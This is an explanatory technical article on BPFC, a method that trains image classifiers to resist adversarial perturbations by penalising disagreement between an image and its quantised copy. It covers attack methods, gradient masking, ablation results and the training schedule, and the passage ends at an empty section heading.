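# Training image classifiers to resist adversarial examples by consistency across quantised inputs, without adversarial training

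## Background: adversarial examples, adversarial training and the bits of an image

An image classifier takes the brightness values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, with weights learned from labelled pictures. They do well on ordinary photographs but very badly on deliberately altered ones. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers under attack, lists an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network labels 94.78% of the unmodified test images correctly, which is its clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy, the share it labels correctly when an attacker can shift each brightness value by up to 8 of the 256 levels, is 0.0%, even though people barely notice a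 change that small.

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer keeps generating such examples against the current network and trains on them. It produces the most robust networks but takes a lot of computation. Some researchers have tried to train robust networks without adversarial examples. The main worked-out method is Bit Plane Feature Consistency (BPFC), which Addepalli, B.S. and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*. It penalises a network for giving different outputs to an image and a coarsely quantised copy of it.

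### Why eight brightness levels are enough

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels high and 32 wide, with three colour channels, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out what a large number of inputs does to the simplest kind of classifier, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Write x for the image, w for the weights and η for the attacker's change. The score moves from w·x to w·x + w·η. An attacker who may change no value by more than ε does best to raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one, each by the full ε. Then no product cancels another, and the score moves by

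ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. On a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, eight levels come to 8/255, or about 0.031. Multiply that by 3,072 and the score has moved by 96 times the average weight, although no single value has moved by more than about 3% of its range.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would usually move the score by about twice the size of a typical weight. The harm therefore comes from how the changes are coordinated, so training on random noise prepares a network poorly for it. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Their network mislabelled 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

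Deep networks are not linear, so this explanation is less certain for them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common networks behave linearly enough for the same sum to apply, and they changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, with a change the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more nonlinearity along the direction of the attack than along a random direction, which is evidence against the assumption of near-linear behaviour. The sum still shows that having many inputs is enough to make a classifier fragile, but this may not fully explain why deep networks are fragile.

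### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little until somebody fixes the attacker's powers. Addepalli and colleagues use the most common choice. The attacker starts from an image x with true label y and may submit any image x′ for which

‖x′ − x‖∞ = max over i of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

and wins if the network gives x′ any label other than y. The double bars with the infinity sign denote the maximum norm, the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget ε therefore caps each value separately and puts no limit on how many values change. The attacker also knows everything about the model: its architecture, its weights and the defence itself. Researchers call this a white-box attacker.

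At a budget of 8/255, each of the image's 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, which gives too many permitted images to try them all. An attacker has to search for one that the classifier gets wrong, and when a search fails, a better one might still succeed. Robust accuracy measured by an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and it should be reported with the name of the attack.

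### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

Most searches for adversarial examples use the gradient of the loss L(θ, x, y), which increases as a network with weights θ assigns less probability to the correct label y for an image x. The standard loss is cross-entropy. Developers train the network by computing how the loss changes with each weight and adjusting the weights to lower it, while an attacker computes how it changes with each pixel and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

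The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this once. It computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, keeps only its signs, and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, it finds the worst permitted change exactly, and it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% in a model that tells threes from sevens. For a deep network it gives only a rough estimate of the worst change, because the gradient at x may not predict the loss well at the edge of the budget.

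Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. It usually starts from a random point within the budget, and after each step it clips any value that is more than ε from the original back to within that limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack. The extra steps strengthened the attack on one of the paper's CIFAR-10 networks, whose accuracy at a budget of 8 levels was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The loss often levels off early, so PGD-1000, which takes 1,000 steps, is often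 only slightly stronger than PGD-20.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to a badly chosen step size and to the cross-entropy loss, and developed AutoAttack in response. Their version of PGD starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them when progress stalls. AutoAttack runs it once with the cross-entropy loss and once with a loss built from ratios of differences between logits (the network's class scores before conversion to probabilities). Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change this second loss. AutoAttack also includes FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square Attack, which uses random search with 5,000 queries and no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model still classifies it correctly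 under all four attacks, and the settings are the same for every model. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. In 13 cases the drop exceeded 10 percentage points.

AutoAttack is meant as a minimal test, so a defence that passes it may still fail against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with full knowledge of that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, though nearly all had already faced some adaptive attack. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and they concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

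### Adversarial training and its cost

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one problem inside another:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker finds the permitted change δ that makes the loss as large as possible for fixed weights. In the outer part, the developer chooses the weights that make this worst loss small on average over the data, where E denotes the average. If the worst loss is small enough for an image, no permitted change can fool the network on it. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of training images, then updates the weights as if the attacked images were the data.

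The inner search makes adversarial training slow. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2 levels each on CIFAR-10. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, as does the weight update, so every update takes eight such pairs of passes instead of the one in ordinary training. The developer also can't generate the attacked images once and reuse them, because each update changes the network's weak points. On a single graphics card, Addepalli and colleagues measured 39.6 seconds for one pass through the CIFAR-10 training data with ordinary training and 257.8 seconds with PGD. Robust classification also seems to need larger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained small ones against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every image.

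Adversarial training has kept improving. RobustBench lists the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The adversarially trained network at the top of its table, from 2024, reaches 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. Its developers used 300 million synthetic images to train it.

### Gradient masking

Replacing the inner search with a single FGSM step reduces computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that at large perturbation budgets it produces networks with no resistance to PGD. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues explained how that can happen in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). Training against a one-step attack can reach a low loss in two ways. Either the network has no adversarial examples near its inputs, or they are still there but the gradient points in a harmless direction, so the single step produces an easy image.

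The second outcome is a case of gradient masking, in which the gradients do not lead attacks to adversarial examples that exist nearby. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes it as one of the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and then breaks. Large logits can be enough to cause it. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 model whose logits were so large that the computed gradient was zero at almost every pixel. Their cross-entropy attack left 79.67% accuracy, while the attack with the scale-free loss cut it to 41.16%.

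Gradient masking can also come from a defence's design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes defences that break the gradient by construction, for instance with a step that has no useful derivative or with random changes to the input. Rounding pixel values before classification is such a step, so masking is a concern for any defence built on coarse images. BPFC avoids this most obvious source of masking because it rounds images only during training, and the trained network takes the ordinary image. However, the *Ensemble Adversarial Training* result shows that a network can also acquire masking during training. A list of five warning signs helps to detect masking, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample that passes the list even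 though its apparent robustness comes from masking.

### High bits, low bits and the idea behind BPFC

Computers commonly store each brightness value as eight binary digits. A bit plane is the map of one of these digits across all the pixels of an image. Plane 7 holds the most significant digit and plane 0 the least significant.

| Bit plane | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
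| Worth in brightness levels | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Pixel at 180 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same pixel raised to 188 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pixel at 127 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same pixel raised to 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Planes 7, 6 and 5 of the pixel at 180 add up to 160, and the other five supply the remaining 20. Across a whole photograph, the top three planes give a blocky but recognisable picture, while the bottom five hold mainly fine detail. An attacker who raises the pixel by 8 levels changes only plane 3, so the coarse value stays at 160. Addepalli and colleagues reason that if the high bits carry the coarse image and small perturbations mostly alter the low ones, a network should be hard to fool when the low bits can refine its prediction but never overturn it. This idea extends a remark by Goodfellow and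 colleagues that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than the precision of its input.

That argument has exceptions, as the last two rows of the table show. Raising a pixel by a single level, from 127 to 128, flips all eight bits. If brightness values are spread evenly from 0 to 255 and the attacker raises one by the full 8 levels, the change reaches the top three planes for 56 of the 256 starting values, or about 22%, and the coarse value jumps by 32 levels each time. Addepalli and colleagues acknowledge this overflow and add random noise before rounding to reduce its effect.

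Addepalli and colleagues present the idea as a lesson from human vision, which in their account forms a coarse impression first and processes detail about 51 milliseconds later. The figure comes from *Global and Fine Information Coded by Single Neurons in the Temporal Visual Cortex* (Sugase and colleagues, 1999), a study of single neurons in macaque monkeys looking at faces and geometric shapes. The earliest part of the neurons' response distinguished monkey faces, human faces and shapes, and information about identity or expression followed on average 51 milliseconds later. "Global" in that study refers to a broad category, not to the high-order bits of a pixel. The comparison explains the motivation for the method but is not evidence that it works.

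The builder of such a defence must first decide how to coarsen the images, since discarding too few bits leaves much of the attacker's allowed perturbation intact and discarding too many destroys the picture. The builder must also choose how heavily to penalise disagreement between the two views of an image during training, because a heavy penalty can reduce accuracy on clean images. The defence then needs tests that a model cannot pass merely by masking its gradients. Addepalli and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training gives the best results, so the remaining question is whether the computing saved is worth the robustness lost.

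## Making the coarse copy of an image

Addepalli and colleagues make the quantised copy of a training image in four steps, for which the developer chooses only k, the number of low bits to discard. BPFC's consistency loss then penalises differences between the network's logits for the image and the copy.

### The four steps

The symbol x stands for one brightness value in the image, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The same steps apply to each value separately.

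1. Add noise: x₁ = x + u, where u is a random number drawn evenly from the interval (−2^(k−2), 2^(k−2)).
2. Set the last k bits to zero: x₂ = x₁ − (x₁ mod 2^k), where "mod" means the remainder after division.
3. Shift up by half a bin: x₃ = x₂ + 2^(k−1).
4. Clip to the permitted range: q(x) = min(max(x₃, 0), 255).

For CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues set k to 5, so the noise runs from −8 to 8 and step 2 rounds down to a multiple of 32. This divides the scale into eight bins of 32 levels each. Step 3 then shifts every value to the middle of its bin, so the usual outputs are 16, 48, 80 and so on up to 240. The shift keeps the rounding error between −16 and +16. Without it, the coarse copy would be about 16 levels too dark on average, because rounding down can only lower a value.

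For example, the noise moves a pixel at 100 to somewhere between 92 and 108. Three quarters of that interval lies above the bin edge at 96, so with probability 0.75 the value rounds down to 96 and shifts up to 112. Otherwise it rounds down to 64 and shifts up to 80.

The chance that a pixel ends up at a given bin centre depends only on its distance d from that centre. For k = 5, the chance is 1 up to a distance of 8, then falls linearly as (24 − d)/16 and reaches 0 at 24. A pixel can therefore move by almost 24 levels, up to 8 from the noise and up to 16 from the rounding. For example, a pixel at 89 becomes 112 one time in sixteen.

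| Original value | Range after noise | Coarse value (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 to 8 | 0 (50%) or 16 (50%) |
| 100 | 92 to 108 | 80 (25%) or 112 (75%) |
| 112 | 104 to 120 | 112 (always) |
| 127 | 119 to 135 | 112 (56%) or 144 (44%) |
| 128 | 120 to 136 | 112 (50%) or 144 (50%) |
| 255 | 247 to 263 | 240 (56%) or 255 (44%) |

Clipping matters only near the two ends of the scale. A black pixel at 0 has an even chance of going negative in step 1. If it does, it rounds down to −32, shifts up to −16 and is clipped to 0. A white pixel at 255 can reach 256 or more in step 1, which would take it to 272, and clipping brings it back to 255. The coarse copy can therefore contain ten values, the eight bin centres plus pure black and pure white.

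Two programming mistakes can give black pixels the wrong value. Some languages return a negative remainder for a negative number, which turns every black pixel into 16. If the code adds the noise while the image is still in unsigned 8-bit form, a value of −3 wraps round to 253 and a black pixel turns nearly white. Converting the image to floating-point numbers before adding the noise, and using a remainder that is never negative, avoids both mistakes. Training doesn't need the derivative of the rounding step, because it computes gradients with respect to the network's weights, not the pixels.

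### What happens at a bin edge

Discarding the low bits doesn't remove the attack, because rounding can enlarge a small change. For example, 127 and 128 are one level apart but differ in all eight bits, and rounding without noise sends them to 112 and 144, which are 32 levels apart. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022), which studies quantisation inside networks, credits it with lower sensitivity only away from the quantisation boundaries.

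If an attacker raises evenly spread values by 8 levels, away from the top of the scale, one in four crosses an edge and its coarse value rises by 32 levels. The average coarse value therefore still rises by 8 levels, the same as before rounding. The root-mean-square change (the square root of the average squared change) gives more weight to large changes, and rounding doubles it from 8 levels to 16.

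Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, measured a similar effect inside a network. They attacked 128 CIFAR-10 test images at budgets from 1 to 8 levels and compared the first layer's outputs for the clean and attacked versions, with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding brought the outputs closer together when the attack was small and drove them further apart once it exceeded about 3 levels. Lin and colleagues expected rounding the pixels themselves to help, because 8 levels is a small part of the 256-level pixel range. In the calculation above, however, rounding evenly spread values enlarges the root-mean-square change for every attack smaller than a bin, so it can help only where values bunch together away from the bin edges.

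How well quantisation removes small changes depends on the images. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that most pixels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are close to pure black or pure white. If the only bin edge is halfway between black and white, a small change can't push those pixels across it. Pixel values in colour photographs have no such gap. Preserving the content of these photographs takes many narrow bins, so an attacker can easily push pixels near an edge into the next bin.

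The noise in step 1 reduces the effect of the bin edges but doesn't remove it. A pixel value of 127 becomes 144 in 44% of draws, and 128 does so in 50%. Averaged over many draws, the coarse value is 126 for 127 and 128 for 128, so a one-level difference in the image changes the average coarse value by two levels, compared with 32 under rounding alone. If an attacker can change a pixel by up to 8 levels, the noise reduces the largest possible change in its average coarse value from 32 to 16. The noise only affects pixel values within 8 levels of a bin edge, which are about half of all values. The rest always go to the same bin centre.

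A bin edge in BPFC is a flaw in the training signal but gives the attacker no direct opening, because the trained network receives the full image. Under plain rounding, a pixel at 127 always moves down by 15 levels and a pixel at 128 always moves up by 16. The network is never trained on a coarse copy in which the pixel at 127 is brighter, though an attacker is free to brighten it. With noise, training includes changes in both directions. Some gaps remain, since a pixel at exactly 112 is at a bin centre and never moves, so the penalty gives the network no training on changes to that pixel in that image.

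### Choosing how many bits to discard

Addepalli and colleagues write that k can be chosen from the perturbation budget, but they give no formula. They chose one setting for each of their three small datasets, CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). They state the budgets on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplying by 255 converts them to brightness levels.

| Dataset | Budget | Budget in levels | k | Bin width | Noise | Largest move |
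|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8 | 5 | 32 | ±8 | 24 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 25.5 | 6 | 64 | ±16 | 48 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 76.5 | 7 | 128 | ±32 | 96 |

The last column offers one possible explanation for these choices. A pixel can differ between the image and its coarse copy by at most 3 · 2^(k−2) levels. If that maximum is smaller than the attacker's budget, training never includes changes as large as the attacker's. For a budget of 8 levels, k = 3 would be too small, because it moves pixels by at most 6 levels. The smallest values of k that are large enough are 4 for CIFAR-10, 6 for Fashion-MNIST and 7 for MNIST. The published settings match the last two and are one higher for CIFAR-10. However, many other rules could fit three settings, and Addepalli and colleagues report results for different weights of the consistency loss but not for different values of k. A developer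 with a new budget would therefore have to try values of k near the one this rule gives.

The bins also get coarse quickly, since each extra bit dropped doubles their width. The method doesn't require this doubling. Addepalli and colleagues point out that one could formulate it in any number base, and a developer could also use bins 40 or 50 levels wide, with the noise and the shift scaled to match.

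The upper limit on k comes from the content of the pictures. Chen and colleagues give an example with images of a single pixel, where one class lies near 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other near 1. Rounding to the nearest of 0 and 1 turns both classes into 1, and no classifier can then tell them apart. They also measured the loss on real datasets by rounding each value to the nearest of m evenly spaced levels:

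T(x) = ⌊(m − 1)x + 0.5⌋ / (m − 1)

Here x runs from 0 to 1 and the half-brackets mean rounding down. Unlike BPFC's bin centres, these levels include pure black and pure white, but the number of levels is comparable. On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network scored 95.01% on the original images. With eight levels, the same as the number of BPFC bins at k = 5, it scored 83.66%, and 92.27% after retraining on rounded images. With two levels, it scored 38.30%, and 80.38% after retraining. Three bits per colour therefore keep most of the information needed to classify these photographs, while one bit loses a good deal of it.

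MNIST images can be quantised far more coarsely. Chen and colleagues found that two levels reduced accuracy only from 99.17% to 98.76% without retraining, so k = 7, the highest setting BPFC allows for 8-bit images, loses little accuracy there. On Fashion-MNIST, two levels reduced accuracy from 91.18% to 77.18%, and retraining raised it only to 86.44%, which is a reason to stop at k = 6 and keep four bins.

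The structure of MNIST also makes the large budget of 76.5 levels manageable. If an attacker raises a black pixel from 0 to 76, then with k = 7 the noise can take it no higher than 108, which is below the only edge in the middle of the scale, at 128. Its coarse value is 64, which an untouched black pixel also takes half the time. With k = 6 there would be an edge at 64, and the same attack would usually push the pixel past it. Good results on MNIST are therefore weak evidence that the method works on photographs, where many pixels lie close to an edge whatever the value of k.

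### How much of the effect comes from quantisation

Addepalli and colleagues tested the design on CIFAR-10 by removing parts of it (ablation). One variant rounds the image without adding noise first. Another skips the rounding and compares the image with a copy that has random noise of up to 8 levels added to each value. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with attacks at 8/255. Its last column gives the root-mean-square distance between an original pixel and its altered copy, calculated by assuming evenly spread values and ignoring the clipping.

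| Second copy used in training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | PGD-1000 | Typical move in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, then rounding (full method) | 82.4 | 50.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 10.3 |
| Rounding without noise | 82.6 | 49.2 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 9.2 |
| Noise without rounding | 82.6 | 48.7 | 33.3 | 31.9 | 4.6 |
| None (ordinary training) | 92.3 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

The full method performs best, but its lead over the other two variants is small compared with the improvement all three make over ordinary training. Random noise alone reaches 31.9% under PGD-1000, and adding the quantiser raises this by 2.5 percentage points. Quantisation alone does worse than noise alone. Addepalli and colleagues call the results with noise comparable, and suggest this is because noise of this size also reduces the importance of the low bits.

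That explanation is plausible, but if noise works nearly as well, most of the robustness comes from penalising disagreement between two nearby versions of an image, and how the second version is made matters much less. Random noise alone is a poor defence, as Goodfellow and colleagues found when they trained on noisy digits, so the penalty must be what makes it useful here.

Addepalli and colleagues argue that rounding might have an advantage of its own because it makes locally correlated changes, which resemble adversarial perturbations more closely than independent noise does. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so rounding tends to move them together. In a patch of sky where every value is near 100, plain rounding raises the whole patch by about 12 levels. The ablation gives this argument little support. Adding noise before rounding breaks up the pattern, leaving a quarter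 of that patch at 80 and the rest at 112, yet it raises robust accuracy from 30.1% to 34.4%. The gain may come from softer bin edges, or from variety, since plain rounding gives the same coarse copy of an image every time, while the noise produces a new one at each pass through the data.

The comparison with noise is also uneven, because noise of up to 8 levels typically moves a pixel less than half as far as the full quantiser does. The noise would have to reach about 18 levels in each direction to match the quantiser's typical move of 10.3 levels, but Addepalli and colleagues report only the version with 8. Stronger noise might close the remaining gap of 2.5 points or widen it. Until somebody runs that test, the contribution of quantisation itself is uncertain and could be zero.

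The gap may be partly due to chance. With 10,000 test images, the choice of images makes each figure uncertain by about half a point, too little to explain a difference of 2.5. But two networks trained in the same way from different random starting weights can differ in robustness, and only repeated training runs would show by how much. Addepalli and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, and the page for their code, val-iisc's *Bit Plane Feature Consistency Regularizer*, lists only one robust accuracy per dataset for the method.

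## Training the network to agree with its coarse view

With the coarse copies made, BPFC needs a loss that compares them with the originals. Addepalli and colleagues add the consistency loss to the ordinary classification loss, so an image x with label y contributes

L(x, y) = −log f_y(x) + λ · ‖g(x) − g(q(x))‖₂²

In the first term, f_y(x) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, and its negative logarithm is the cross-entropy. In the second term, g(x) is the list of logits for the image and g(q(x)) is the list for its quantised copy. The squared double bars denote the squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding logits. The developer sets λ, the weight of the second term.

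### One minibatch and one image

BPFC training updates the network's weights after each minibatch, a small group of images (128 for CIFAR-10). Each update takes five steps.

1. Draw fresh noise and make a quantised copy of each image.
2. Pass the originals and the copies through the same network and keep both sets of logits.
3. Compute the cross-entropy from the originals and their labels.
4. Compute the squared distance between each original's logits and its copy's, and multiply it by λ.
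5. Average the sum of the two terms over the minibatch, compute its gradient with respect to the weights, and take one step downhill.

The gradient in step 5 runs through both sets of logits, so the update pulls the original's logits towards the copy's as well as the copy's towards the original's. This is one way the penalty can reduce clean accuracy. Training also requires holding the results for both batches in memory at once, as *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (2019) points out for a method with the same structure.

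The following logits are invented. Suppose a network chooses between three classes and the image shows a frog.

| | Frog | Truck | Bird | Probability of frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits for the original | 3 | 1 | 0 | 84% |
| Logits for the quantised copy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 58% |

The cross-entropy is −log 0.84, or 0.17. The consistency loss is (3 − 2)² + (1 − 1)² + (0 − 1)² = 2. The total loss is 2.17 with λ = 1 and 1,458.17 with λ = 729, the last value in the CIFAR-10 schedule.

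The penalty applies even though the network labels both versions "frog". Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, used a similar squared penalty to learn from few labelled images. They noted that matching the whole output is a much stronger requirement than matching the final label. They compared probabilities, and comparing logits is stricter still. If the copy's logits were 4, 2 and 1, its probabilities would be identical to the original's, but the penalty would rise to 3.

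### What each term prevents

Without the consistency loss, the method is ordinary training, which leaves no robust accuracy under PGD. The cross-entropy is also needed because it rewards logits that separate the classes. Otherwise, the network could reduce the consistency loss to zero by giving every image the same logits. The cross-entropy uses the full image, so the network can still draw on fine detail where that helps, and Addepalli and colleagues credit this term with preserving clean accuracy.

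The network can also lower the consistency loss by making all its logits smaller, which the cross-entropy only partly prevents. Dividing every logit in the invented example by ten reduces the consistency loss from 2 to 0.02 and raises the cross-entropy from 0.17 to 0.94. With λ = 1, the total falls from 2.17 to 0.96. The order of the classes stays the same for every input, so an attacker needs exactly the same change to the image as before.

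Networks trained with related methods have shown signs of lowering their loss by shrinking their logits. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) tested a penalty on the distance between the logits of unmodified images and raised the possibility that the network was learning to produce smaller logits. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) then found that this penalty, and another on the size of the logits, made adversarial examples harder to find without making the network robust. BPFC compares two versions of the same image, so its consistency loss can also fall because the network has become less sensitive to small changes, and the loss alone doesn't show whether this has happened or the logits have shrunk.

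### Why the copy does not enter the cross-entropy

A developer could also give the coarse copy its original's label and train on it as an extra image, which is ordinary data augmentation. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) gives a reason to avoid this. Its method has the same two-part loss as BPFC, but the second image is a noisy copy and the aim is to resist ordinary distortions such as JPEG compression. When Zheng, Song and colleagues trained an image-ranking network directly on noisy images, it fitted the original task less well. On a brightness scale of 0 to 1, noise of strength 0.1 lowered its score from 7,312 to 6,300, and noise of strength 0.2 lowered it to 5,065. They therefore computed the task loss on the original images alone.

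The same reasoning applies to coarse images. Some photographs are hard to classify without their fine detail, and training with a label on the coarse copy would push the network to classify them anyway. Leaving the copy out of the cross-entropy matters less as λ grows. If the two lists of logits are nearly equal, the copy's cross-entropy is nearly equal to the original's, and the network has in effect learned to classify the coarse image too. Addepalli and colleagues report no variant that includes the copy in the cross-entropy, so the evidence for this choice comes from stability training. They also tried replacing the squared distance with the sum of absolute differences, which raised accuracy under PGD only by masking the gradients.

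### The training recipe

Addepalli and colleagues use ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, for CIFAR-10. For their two greyscale datasets, they use LeNet, a much smaller network, with two added convolutional layers. An epoch is one pass through the training images, and validation images are labelled images that the developer does not use to update the weights.

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
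|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 40,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Validation images | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Epochs | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Minibatch size | 128 | 64 | 64 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Bits discarded (k) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| λ | 1, 9, 81, 729 | 25 | 30 |

All three use stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9 and a weight decay of 0.0005. Momentum carries part of each update into the next, and weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, drops by a factor of 5 three times during training. val-iisc lists Python 2.7.15 and PyTorch 1.0.0 for the published code, so running it today requires an old software environment or some porting.

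Anyone rewriting the code has to choose whether to pass the originals and copies through the network together or separately, because the published algorithm doesn't specify. The choice slightly changes the logits, since ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network by their average and spread in the current batch.

### Raising lambda in steps

On CIFAR-10, λ starts at 1 and increases ninefold every 25 epochs. Addepalli and colleagues explain that the network is already fairly smooth in the first epochs, meaning that small changes to the input change its output little, so a small λ is enough. They report that increasing λ gradually gives better clean accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, clean accuracy rises within very few epochs, so they keep λ fixed throughout training, at 25 for Fashion-MNIST and 30 for MNIST.

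A large weight at the start is risky because the constant solution is easy to reach. On ten classes, a network that gives every class the same logit has a cross-entropy of log 10, or about 2.30, and no consistency loss. With λ = 729, any network with an average squared distance above 2.30/729, or about 0.003, has a higher total loss than this constant network, however well it classifies. A network whose logits are just starting to separate the classes could easily exceed this limit. After 75 epochs at lower weights, the network has had time to learn features that change little between an image and its copy.

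Laine and Aila ran into this problem too. They raised the weight of their penalty from zero over the first 80 epochs and found it very important to do this slowly, because otherwise the network easily got stuck in a state where it did not classify the data meaningfully. The danger was probably greater for them, since only 4,000 images had labels in their main CIFAR-10 test. Zheng and colleagues trained without the penalty first and added it only while fine-tuning the last layers. They found no difference in performance when they used it from the start, but they tried no penalty weights above 1.

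By the end of CIFAR-10 training, λ has grown 729-fold and the learning rate has fallen 125-fold. For gradients of the same size, the consistency loss therefore changes the weights about six times as much per update as it did at the start, while the cross-entropy changes them 1/125 as much. In the last 25 epochs, the updates mostly push the network towards agreement between the two views.

Addepalli and colleagues trained for 125 epochs on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They multiplied λ by 9 at epochs 35 and 70 and by 20 at epoch 95, bringing it to 1,620. They made the last increase larger to improve robustness, and did not tune the settings specifically for ImageNet because training on it takes so much computation.

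### What a larger lambda buys

For CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues varied the factor that multiplies the weight at each increase, while keeping the starting weight at 1 and the number of increases at three. Larger factors lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy, until clean accuracy levelled off at about 70% and robust accuracy at about 40%. Because the factor is applied three times, a moderate change in it has a large effect on the final weight.

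| Factor | Final λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-50 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 729 | 82.4% | 34.7% |
| 15 | 3,375 | 75.28% | 40.6% |

Raising λ from 9 to 15 lowers clean accuracy by 7.1 percentage points and raises robust accuracy by 5.9. Addepalli and colleagues call 15 the best trade-off but give no criterion, and the sum of the two accuracies is slightly higher at 9. They chose 9 for their main results because its clean accuracy matches that of their adversarially trained network, 82.7%, which makes the robust accuracies easier to compare. They set λ for the other two datasets in the same way. This makes the comparison fair, but it requires an adversarially trained network. A developer who wants to avoid adversarial training altogether has to decide separately how much clean accuracy to give up.

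Penalties on logit distance can reduce clean accuracy in adversarial training as well. In *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared PGD training with and without a penalty on the squared distance between the logits of an image and its adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 50.29% to 52.37%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.28% to 79.74% and accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, at 46.13% against 46.33%. They proposed dividing each logit vector by its length before the comparison, so that only the relative sizes of the logits count. In BPFC, this would remove the reward for simply shrinking the logits. *Robust Alignment* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether consistency penalties can improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy in adversarial training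 without extra data.

If λ is too small, the network stays close to an ordinary one, with clean accuracy near 92% and accuracy under PGD near zero. FGSM is too weak to check for this reliably. If λ is too large, clean accuracy falls on both training and test images, and further increases no longer add robustness. In the extreme case, the cross-entropy stays near 2.30 and the network predicts almost at random. The total loss is unreliable for detecting these problems because a ninefold increase in λ also multiplies the consistency part by nine. It is more useful to record the cross-entropy and the consistency term separately, without the factor λ, along with the average size of the logits.

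### Attacks in the choice of the final network

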